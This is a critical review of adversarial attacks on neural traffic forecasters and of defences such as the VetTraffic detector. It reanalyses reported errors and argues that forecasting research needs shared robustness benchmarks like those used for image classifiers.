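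That forecaster was already adversarially trained on the jam-shaped attack, and its parameters stay frozen. At each training step, Zhang computes a new attack through the whole system, then adjusts the detector and adapter. The loss penalises forecast errors on clean and attacked inputs, and errors in labelling the altered sensors. Zhang keeps the version with the lowest error under attack on validation data. The version from before this training is also a candidate, so VetTraffic can fall back on the frozen forecaster if the adapter doesn't help.

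VetTraffic is a learned way of repairing the data, although Zhang presents it as an alternative to repair. The forecaster receives the sum of the raw reading and the adapter's output, so if B reports 30 km/h and the adapter adds 20, the forecaster gets 50. Zhang describes the suspicion score as an extra input that lets the forecaster keep the raw reading and learn to discount it, but the forecaster is frozen, so it can't learn, and it doesn't receive the raw reading separately.

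### Results on fifteen cases

The table gives the MAE over the attacked corridor in mph, except for PeMS-D4, where it is in vehicles per five minutes. "Trained" means adversarial training on the jam-shaped attack. In the wider attack, the attacker alters sensors up to two links from the corridor instead of one. The clean errors are for the undefended models.

| Forecaster and data | Clean | Jam-shaped: trained | Jam-shaped: VetTraffic | Wider: trained | Wider: VetTraffic |
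|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | 4.0 | 29.3 | 26.6 | 29.5 | 27.2 |
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 1.9 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 13.2 |
| Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 | 6.2 | 36.5 | 32.2 | 37.8 | 33.1 |
| STGCN, METR-LA | 5.9 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| STGCN, PEMS-BAY | 2.1 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 25.6 | 22.3 |
| STGCN, PeMS-D4 | 7.1 | 26.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 | 21.7 |
| DCRNN, METR-LA | 3.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 23.2 |
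| DCRNN, PEMS-BAY | 2.0 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 31.4 | 26.3 |
| DCRNN, PeMS-D4 | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 42.0 | 35.8 |
| STTN, METR-LA | 4.7 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| STTN, PEMS-BAY | 2.1 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 21.0 | 15.6 |
| STTN, PeMS-D4 | 6.5 | 17.5 | 17.2 | 21.1 | 20.4 |
| STAGGCN, METR-LA | 6.5 | 59.3 | 50.0 | 61.5 | 52.3 |
| STAGGCN, PEMS-BAY | 2.1 | 34.2 | 27.1 | 40.4 | 33.2 |
| STAGGCN, PeMS-D4 | 6.3 | 32.8 | 32.4 | 34.4 | 34.1 |

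Most of the improvement comes from training on the jam-shaped attack, which cuts the undefended models' error by a median of 55%. VetTraffic cuts the remaining error by a median of 12%. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, the error falls from 41.1 to 14.3 mph with training and to 11.9 mph with VetTraffic.

The tie came with STGCN on METR-LA, where VetTraffic fell back on the frozen forecaster, and the loss came with STTN on the same dataset. Two of the 13 wins are by only 0.3 and 0.4 vehicles. Zhang repeated three cases with different random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.4, so those two wins could be due to chance. The largest gain is 9.3 mph, for STAGGCN on METR-LA, although Zhang writes that the gains reach 6.7. With STTN on PeMS-D4, VetTraffic also does worse than RDAT, whose error was 13.6 vehicles.

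Under attack, Graph WaveNet's error on METR-LA is 30.5 mph without a defence and 26.6 mph with both training and detection, compared with 4.0 mph on clean data. The two defences together therefore remove only about 15% of the error the attack adds. Zhang calls METR-LA the noisiest of the three graphs and expects VetTraffic to help little where readings are noisy.

Zhang reports that VetTraffic does not reduce accuracy on clean data, but gives no clean-data errors for any defended model. Starting the adapter at zero doesn't guarantee that accuracy is preserved, because training then changes the adapter, and Zhang picks the final version by its error under attack. The claim also compares VetTraffic with the adversarially trained forecaster, which may itself be less accurate than an ordinary one. In 2023, for example, adversarial training with RDAT raised STGCN's clean-data error on PeMS-D4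 by 23%. An operator would need to know how adversarial training and the detector together affect accuracy on clean data.

### A wider jam and simpler detectors

Zhang argues that the detector, unlike adversarial training, should work against attacks it has never seen because it learns to recognise violations of traffic physics. The main evidence is that VetTraffic's median advantage is 15% under the wider attack, slightly more than the 12% under the attack it trained on. But both defences do worse under the wider attack, and STTN's error on PEMS-BAY roughly triples with either one.

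In three cases, Zhang widened the attack further. Each entry gives the error with adversarial training and then with VetTraffic.

| Forecaster and data | One link | Two links | Three links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 14.4 / 11.7 | 16.1 / 13.2 | 18.8 / 15.3 |
| STGCN, PEMS-BAY | 13.7 / 12.6 | 25.6 / 22.3 | 34.8 / 32.8 |
| Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 | 36.7 / 32.0 | 38.1 / 33.1 | 43.2 / 37.0 |

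Zhang concludes that the advantage grows as the attack differs more from the one used in training. The advantage does grow for Graph WaveNet, but on PEMS-BAY it stays at 18% to 19% of the error. For STGCN, it rises from 1.1 to 3.3 mph and then falls to 2.0 mph.

The wider attack is also a weak test of the argument, because it has the same target and penalties as the original and only reaches more sensors. The norm-bounded attack is a different kind, but Zhang says the defences tied on it because the frozen forecaster already resists it. Zhang has therefore not yet shown that VetTraffic has an advantage against a different kind of attack. Zhang reports no test of the opposite attack, in which false normal speeds hide a real jam.

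An ablation measures how much the traffic residuals contribute. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, the error is 14.2 mph with adversarial training alone, 13.8 mph with a plain detector and 11.8 mph with the complete VetTraffic. On PeMS-D4, the plain detector does slightly better than the complete version, with an error of 31.2 vehicles against 32.1. A simpler version, which seems to give the adapter only the suspicion score, beats the complete one in two of the three cases tested.

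The ablation does not include an adapter trained for as long on attacked inputs without a detector. Even the plain detector cuts the error on PeMS-D4 by 5.4 vehicles, but some or all of that reduction could come from the adapter's extra training.

### Five miles of freeway

In one attack on PEMS-BAY that Zhang describes, the attacker lowers the readings on a five-sensor corridor from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, while the true speed is 68.1 mph. Five miles take $300/v$ minutes at $v$ mph.

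| | Speed (mph) | Travel time (min) | False delay (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True traffic | 68.1 | 4.4 | |
| Undefended forecast | 31 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial training | 53.9 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| VetTraffic | 60.3 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

The attack more than doubles the travel time predicted by the undefended forecaster, and adds 26% with adversarial training and 13% with VetTraffic. Zhang writes that the 26% increase is enough to make a navigation service reroute drivers, but that depends on how long the alternative route takes. The service would send drivers onto a 5.3-minute alternative with adversarial training but not with VetTraffic, and onto a 4.7-minute one with either defence.

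The false readings are 9.5 mph too low, but the undefended model's forecast is 37 mph too low. A method that repeated the latest reading would predict about 58.6 mph, which is closer to the true speed than the forecast from adversarial training and only 1.7 mph worse than VetTraffic's. In this case, the defences mostly remove the error that the neural network adds to that in the readings.

### Attackers who know about the detector

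Many detectors for images failed once attackers took them into account, so Zhang gave the attacker full access to VetTraffic, including its gradients. In one test, the attacker also tried to keep the suspicion scores low, which raised the error for Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY from 11.9 to 13.6 mph, still below the 14.2 mph of adversarial training alone. VetTraffic lost about three-quarters of its advantage over adversarial training, though Zhang says the attacker gained little.

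The result also suggests that the standard attack was not as strong as it could be. Avoiding detection is an extra constraint on the attacker, so it should have reduced the damage if the standard attack had already found the most harmful readings.

The error under attack also rises with the number of attack steps, from 5.1 at 10 steps to 23.8 at 80. The main results use 40. Zhang takes the steady rise as evidence against gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients an attacker needs without removing the weakness. That is reasonable, but the rise also means the attack was still improving after 40 steps, whereas the damage to undefended models levelled off between 20 and 40.

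Zhang doesn't name the forecaster in this test. If it is Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, as in the test with suspicion scores, lengthening the attack from 40 to 80 steps doubled the error. There is no matching figure for adversarial training at 80 steps, so it is unclear whether VetTraffic keeps its lead under the longer attack.

### Counts that have to add up

VetTraffic's residuals measure how smoothly readings vary, and an attacker can make false readings smooth. Suppose 200 vehicles pass each of five freeway sensors every five minutes, with no ramps between them, and the attacker reports 200, 175, 150, 125 and 100. Each of the three middle readings equals the average of its neighbours, so comparing them doesn't reveal the attack. But the readings imply that 25 more vehicles enter each section than leave it every five minutes, so after an hour 300 vehicles would have to be standing on every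 section.

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle, the conservation of flow, to pedestrian counters in Melbourne. Its model uses 58 counters to estimate how many people walk along each of 9,842 street segments, counting the two directions separately. It raises an alarm if the counts differ too much from its predictions or if too many people seem to appear or vanish at junctions. The alarm threshold is set so that about 1% of clean hours trigger a false alarm. An attacker with full access then looks for the most harmful false counts that stay below the threshold.

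With one counter, this attacker could misplace 9.4% of the city's pedestrian traffic if the detector ignored conservation and 4.3% if it enforced it, a reduction of 54%. With 20 counters, about a third of the total, the reduction was 19%. With five, it was 39% on the real street network but 9% on a graph that linked places by distance. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that an attacker can satisfy a smoothness rule but finds it harder to satisfy one based on where people can walk. Enforcing conservation raised the error on clean data by 1.5%. The researchers tested one attack method and acknowledge that a stronger one could reduce the benefit.

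The same rule could help on PeMS-D4, which records vehicle counts, if the operator also counted traffic on the ramps. It doesn't apply directly to METR-LA and PEMS-BAY because they record only speeds, which don't show how many vehicles pass.

Even with the conservation rule, the median delay before an alarm was 64 hours when the attacker controlled five counters and optimised against the detector. That is far too slow to stop someone who wants to divert traffic for one rush hour.

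### Telling a false jam from a real one

Zhang reports that VetTraffic flagged 0% of the slowest quarter of clean inputs and 62% to 100% of inputs under attack. The AUC was between 0.996 and 1, so false readings almost always got a higher suspicion score than real slow traffic.

With detection this accurate, the forecasts should be better. After an alarm, an operator could ignore the live readings and use the historical average, whose hour-ahead error over the whole network is 4.16 mph on METR-LA and 2.88 mph on PEMS-BAY. VetTraffic's error under attack is higher in every case on those datasets, and at least 20 mph on METR-LA. The historical average might do worse on a busy corridor than on the whole network, but probably not by that much. Either the detector misses enough altered sensors to degrade the forecasts, or the adapter uses the scores poorly.

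The test on slow traffic also leaves out the hardest case, an accident that stops traffic within minutes. The sample is a quarter of all inputs, or six hours a day, so it probably consists mostly of rush-hour traffic, which builds up gradually. If a crash blocks the road just past B, B might drop from 60 to 10 km/h while A and C still read 60. All three residuals would then be large, just as if someone had falsified B's reading.

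Zhang didn't test VetTraffic on recorded accidents and concedes that it could mistake a real event for an attack. The adapter might then raise B's reading and hide a jam that drivers need to know about.

A false-alarm rate that rounds to 0% could still be a nuisance. A quarter of a day's input windows on PEMS-BAY produces 23,400 suspicion scores, so a rate of 0.4% would mean more than 90 false alarms a day. Small test sets make such rates hard to estimate. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) reports a detector that caught over 95% of attacks on a temperature forecaster with a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is a single sample in its test set of 100.

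Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues tested their detector on a real shock, the first month of the pandemic in 2020, when pedestrian counts fell by an order of magnitude. It raised false alarms in 42% of hours, compared with 1.1% in 2023 and 2024 data with no attack. The detector's threshold adapts to new conditions, but it took 19 days to recover, which is far too slow for a crash that clears in an afternoon.

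## Why robustness research on forecasting trails that on classifiers

Zhang tested VetTraffic against an attacker who knew about it, which researchers have expected of new defences for image classifiers since about 2018. Researchers who work on image classifiers also share a standard set of attacks and a public leaderboard, while the rules for testing vary between traffic papers. Even so, classifiers are far from robust. In April 2026, the best model on the leaderboard's main test mislabelled 26% of small photographs when an attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3% of full brightness.

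### The rules for testing classifiers

A classifier's label is either right or wrong, so researchers can score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the defended model labels correctly under attack. They also agree on perturbation budgets. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of the full range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

Adaptive testing became a habit because a series of defences failed. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images. A year later, they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven worked by hiding the gradients that attackers use. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Florian Tramèr and colleagues later broke many defences whose inventors had run their own adaptive tests.

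AutoAttack is a set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose, which makes results from different papers easier to compare. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. A third searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth only queries the model, so it can still succeed when a defence hides the gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

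The RobustBench leaderboard tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack and accepts stronger attacks from outsiders. It generally admits only models that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't run an optimisation to produce their answer. Most of the traffic forecasters would meet these criteria, but DeepAR and GenCast would not because they draw random samples in normal use.

According to RobustBench, defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness, unless they come with a proof. Defences with a proof are usually scored by certified accuracy, the share of images that the model labels correctly and that are proven safe from any attack within the budget. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues used randomised smoothing to reach a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet against changes with a combined size, $\|\delta\|_2$, of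 up to 0.5. Changing one colour value of one pixel by half its full range is a change of size 0.5.

### The best classifiers in 2026

The leading model in RobustBench's April 2026 standings for CIFAR-10 labels 93.68% of images correctly without an attack and 73.71% under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who presented the model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), describe the robustness of image classifiers as "still unsolved".

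The second entry, MeanSparse, shows why a fixed set of attacks isn't enough. It modifies the leading classifier by flattening small variations in its internal values. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. But the flattening gives an attacker poor gradients, and an attack that computed gradients using a smoother substitute function cut the score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists it as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, based on its AutoAttack score.

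Bunzel compared 186 robust classifiers from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The robust models averaged 53.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 46.7% on ImageNet, where the attack budget is half as large. On clean images, they were on average 7.6 and 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or similar architecture. Bunzel objects that papers on robust classifiers rarely report this loss of accuracy. Two traffic papers, one by Liu, Liu and Jiang and one by Liu, Zhang and Liu, do list the undefended model's clean error beside those of the defended models.

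### Six traffic papers side by side

The table compares the main tests in six papers on traffic forecasters. The 35 mph figure is based on an assumed speed range of 0 to 70 mph. "White-box only" means the attacker apparently had the defended model's gradients but did not otherwise design the attack around the defence.

| Paper | Data | Forecasters | Sensors altered | Largest change to a reading | Attacker knows | Measure | Steps | Adaptive attack |
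|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021) | 200 PeMS sensors | STGCN, DCRNN, Graph WaveNet | 1 (0.5%) | 15 km/h | Model | Relative rise in percentage error | Not given | No |
| Zhu and colleagues (2021) | Los Angeles, Hong Kong | STGCN, T-GCN, A3T-GCN | Depends on their links | Down to zero or up by half | Outputs | Change in forecast | 30,000 | No |
| Poudel and Li (2021) | 150 Los Angeles sensors | DCRNN, GCGRNN | All | 0.2 standard deviations | Outputs | RMSE | 1 or 10 | No |
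| Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) | PEMS-BAY, METR-LA | Graph WaveNet and three others | 10% | 35 mph | Model | MAE, whole network | 5 | White-box only |
| Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023) | PEMS-BAY, PeMS-D4 | Graph WaveNet, ASTGCN, STGCN | 20% | 35 mph on PEMS-BAY | Model and future | MAE, whole network | 5 | White-box only |
| Zhang (2026), norm-bounded | METR-LA, PEMS-BAY, PeMS-D4 | Five models | 5 sensors | 0.5, scale not given | Model and future | MAE, corridor | 30 | Results not given |
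| Zhang (2026), jam-shaped | The same | The same | 5 and those linked to them | No cap | Model | MAE, corridor | 40 | Yes |

The ranking of the attacks depends on the measure, as results for Graph WaveNet on speed data from the Bay Area or elsewhere in California show. The 2022 attack does the most damage across the whole network, adding 4.16 mph to the average error. The jam-shaped attack adds 39.2 mph at five sensors, or 0.6 mph when averaged over all 325. The single-sensor attack raises the percentage error by 15.5%. The same rise would add about 0.2 mph to the clean error of 1.30 mph that Wu and colleagues reported for forecasts 15 minutes ahead.

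But the single-sensor attack also uses far less false data. It changes one reading by up to 15 km/h (9.3 mph) at each time step and adds 0.2 mph of error at each of 200 sensors. That comes to 40 mph in total, or about 4.3 mph of error for every mph of false data. The 2022 attack can change 32 readings by 35 mph each, or 1,120 mph in all, and adds about 1,350 mph of error across the network, which is about 1.2 mph for every mph of false data. The single-sensor attack therefore produces more error per mph of false data, although it has the smallest effect on the network. Zhang doesn't report the total size of the changes in the jam-shaped attack, so the same ratio can't be calculated for it.

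Zhang reports the error on the road under attack, but the earlier papers mostly don't. Liu, Liu and Jiang give one example from a morning peak, in which accuracy at the altered sensors fell by 60.4%, but not the error in mph. Even if every paper used the same measure, the results would not show which attack is strongest, because the attackers have very different access to the network. A fair comparison would run all three attacks on the same forecaster, with the same sensors and the same limit on how much each reading can change.

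### Clean errors that don't match

Graph WaveNet's clean error on METR-LA is 3.53 mph an hour ahead according to Wu and colleagues, 4.0 mph in Zhang's test and 6.35 mph in Liu, Liu and Jiang's 2022 work. Zhang's figure covers a single corridor, where traffic may be harder to forecast than average. The 2022 figure covers the whole network, so the choice of roads doesn't explain it. Neither does the amount of data, because Liu, Liu and Jiang list 7,094,304 readings, equal to 34,272 five-minute steps from each of 207 sensors, which covers 119 days of the four-month period.

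Missing readings remain the most likely cause, because the 2022 error formula counts them. But the simplest version of that explanation, in which the data record one reading in 20 as zero and the model forecasts 60 mph, doesn't fit. Those errors alone would give an RMSE of

$$\sqrt{0.05 \times 60^2} \approx 13.4 \text{ mph}$$

and the reported RMSE is only 11.8 mph. A larger number of smaller errors fits better. Suppose one reading in nine is missing and the forecasts for those readings are about 29 mph too high. If the other readings have an MAE of 3.53 mph and an RMSE about twice as large, as on PEMS-BAY, the totals come to about 6.4 and 11.8 mph. Errors of 29 mph are plausible because a forecaster trained on data full of zeros might learn to predict something between zero and the usual speed. Liu, Liu and Jiang don't explain the figure, so this is still a guess.

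The gap is even wider on PeMS-D4, where Graph WaveNet's clean error is 22.4 vehicles per five minutes in the work of Liu, Zhang and Liu and 6.2 in Zhang's. All five of Zhang's forecasters have clean errors between 6.2 and 7.1, so the difference probably comes from the corridor or the data rather than the model. Light traffic would explain it, because errors are usually smaller when counts are low, but Zhang doesn't give the average count.

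Such gaps in clean error distort any result a paper gives as a percentage. An attack that adds ten vehicles to the error raises it by 45% if the clean error is 22.4, but by 161% if the clean error is 6.2.

### No natural line between right and wrong

A forecast of 58 mph when the true speed is 60 is slightly wrong, but no natural threshold separates a small error from a failure. Whether an attack appears widespread or local can therefore depend on the threshold chosen. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun changed one sensor's readings by up to 15 km/h and counted how many of 100 Los Angeles sensors had worse forecasts. With the forecasting model STGCN, the percentage error rose by more than 5% at 69 sensors, by more than 20% at 40 and by more than 40% at only one.

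Classifiers avoid this problem only in part. Their score treats mistaking one breed of dog for another as being just as bad as mistaking a dog for a lorry, and the budget of 8/255 is itself a convention. Forecasting researchers could adopt a convention too. With a tolerance $\tau$ of, say, 5 mph, robust accuracy would be

$$R_\tau = \text{share of forecasts with } \max_{X'} |\hat{y}' - y| \le \tau$$

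where $\hat{y}'$ is the forecast from the altered readings $X'$. The parts of AutoAttack that use PGD or queries would then need only a different loss, and the search for the smallest harmful change would have a boundary to look for. Researchers could report the score for several tolerances, since no single one suits every use.

The one remaining difference would be that a classifier gives one label per image, while a forecaster on PEMS-BAY gives 3,900 separate forecasts per input window. The false readings that most harm one forecast may leave another unchanged or improve it. A benchmark would therefore have to state whether the attacker computes a separate attack for each forecast, which gives the formula above, or one attack for the whole window. Only the second is possible in practice, because each sensor can report only one value at a time.

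### The unknown future

Liu, Liu and Jiang say that attacks on forecasters differ from attacks on classifiers because the attacker doesn't yet know the future values the model is predicting. This makes an attack harder, but it hardly affects someone testing a defence on recorded traffic, where those values are already known.

An attacker who doesn't know future traffic can still guess it well enough. In the 2021 work, guessing whether traffic would be fast or slow gave an error of 0.56%, compared with 3.3% from using the latest speeds as the forecast. In 2022, an attacker who knew the future did only slightly more damage than one who guessed. Attackers of classifiers sometimes lack the true label too, and can use the model's own prediction instead. The unknown future explains some of the ingenuity in the early attack papers, but not why there are no common tests.

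### False jams and real ones

Image researchers keep perturbations small so that the correct label stays the same. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after each colour value has changed by 8/255. In forecasting, there is no such guarantee, because altering the readings can change the best forecast. If sensors A, B and C all report 30 km/h, the best forecast from those readings is a jam, whether or not they are true.

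If a false jam looks exactly like a real one, a forecaster that minimises its average absolute error should predict free-flowing traffic only when more than half of such inputs are attacks. Real jams are far more common than attacks, so even a perfect model would predict congestion from the false readings. Training cannot teach a model to distinguish identical inputs, but a defence could still succeed if the attacker leaves some trace or the operator has another source of data.

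Classifiers also face a version of this problem. Zhang calls the attack shaped like a traffic jam "on-manifold", a term from image research for altered inputs that still look like natural ones. But the standard limits on how much an attacker may change an image are too small to turn one object into another.

Forecasting researchers could also use a small budget. On a scale of 0 to 70 mph, 8/255 is 2.2 mph, or 3.5 km/h, which is too little to fake a jam. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun ran a similar test, changing every sensor's readings by 3 km/h in a single gradient-sign step. The relative error rose by 27.3% for STGCN, 24.4% for DCRNN and 25.8% for Graph WaveNet. An undefended classifier usually gets almost every image wrong at 8/255. Forecasters therefore seem less fragile under very small changes, although a stronger attack would probably do more damage. A benchmark with this budget would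 be easy to run, but it would leave out the attack that Zhang considers most realistic. Of the causes inherent in the problem, this one separates forecasters from classifiers most clearly.

### From a false forecast to a wrong turn

A wrong forecast does harm only when someone acts on it. Suppose a navigation service compares two routes that actually take 10 and 12 minutes. A false delay of 1.5 minutes on the faster route changes nothing. A false delay of 2.5 minutes sends drivers onto the slower route and adds two minutes to their trips, as does a false delay of 20 minutes. If the attack adds the same false delay to both routes, the error doubles but nobody changes route. An attack that raises the mean absolute error (MAE) slightly can therefore do more harm than one that raises it a great deal.

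Forecast errors at traffic signals also have to pass a threshold before they cause lasting queues. At a junction with a 72-second cycle, a controller might divide 60 seconds of green between two roads in proportion to their forecast traffic. Each road can discharge 1,800 vehicles per hour while its light is green. If 600 vehicles per hour arrive on each road, both get 30 seconds, enough for 750 vehicles per hour. An attack that doubles the forecast for one road cuts the other road's green time to 20 seconds, enough for only 500 vehicles per hour, and the queue there grows by 100 vehicles every hour. If only 400 vehicles per hour arrive on each road, the same attack causes no lasting queue.

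Most of the traffic papers examine how attacks change the forecast, but not how the changed forecast affects traffic. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun warn that false forecasts could cause a "city-scale breakdown", but a 15% rise in percentage error doesn't show that. Zhang goes one step further and converts forecast speeds into travel times, but doesn't simulate drivers. Chen and colleagues simulated a junction in 2018, but they fed false vehicle positions to the signal controller without a forecaster in between.

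Recorded data alone aren't enough to answer the question. If drivers leave the road with the false jam, traffic there gets lighter and the other route fills up, so the next true readings differ from those in the dataset. A test would need a traffic simulator in which drivers or signals respond to each forecast, and the resulting traffic provides the readings for the next one.

This difficulty doesn't explain why forecasting lacks an agreed test, because image researchers built their leaderboard without measuring harm, and a wrong label on a CIFAR-10 photograph doesn't hurt anyone. Outside road traffic, researchers have also measured the harm from bad forecasts without a full simulation. Miermont and colleagues counted shortfalls in mobile-network capacity, and Dang-Nhu and colleagues measured losses from share trading.

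### Few groups and private rules

The other causes lie in how researchers have organised the work. Fan Liu and Hao Liu co-wrote both the 2022 attack and RDAT, so the best-known defence was tested mainly against its own authors' version of an attack. Liu, Zhang and Liu also found few earlier studies that fitted their setting, and took most of the methods they compared from work on images and graphs. So few teams were involved that they had little reason to agree on rules.

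The small number of datasets is a weaker explanation, because the four classifier tests that Bunzel drew from the leaderboard also use only three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). The difference is that researchers have tested 98 robust models on the main CIFAR-10 test alone, all with the same images and perturbation budget.

Robustness research on forecasting trails partly because it is newer. Goodfellow and colleagues published the gradient-sign attack in 2014, and the paper describing RobustBench, a leaderboard for the robustness of image classifiers, appeared in 2021. Research on attacking graph-based traffic forecasters is only about five years old, and image research had no such leaderboard at that age. Forecasting researchers, however, have had one to copy.

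Sharing trained models would be a simple start. RobustBench lets anyone download more than 80 robust classifiers, so new attacks can be tested on the same models as earlier ones. Traffic forecasting teams usually train their own. The clean error of an undefended Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY ranges from 1.78 to 2.03 mph across the 2022 and 2023 papers, a wider gap than RDAT's lead over ordinary adversarial training. Both papers have public code, so other researchers could at least rerun the attacks and defences under common rules.
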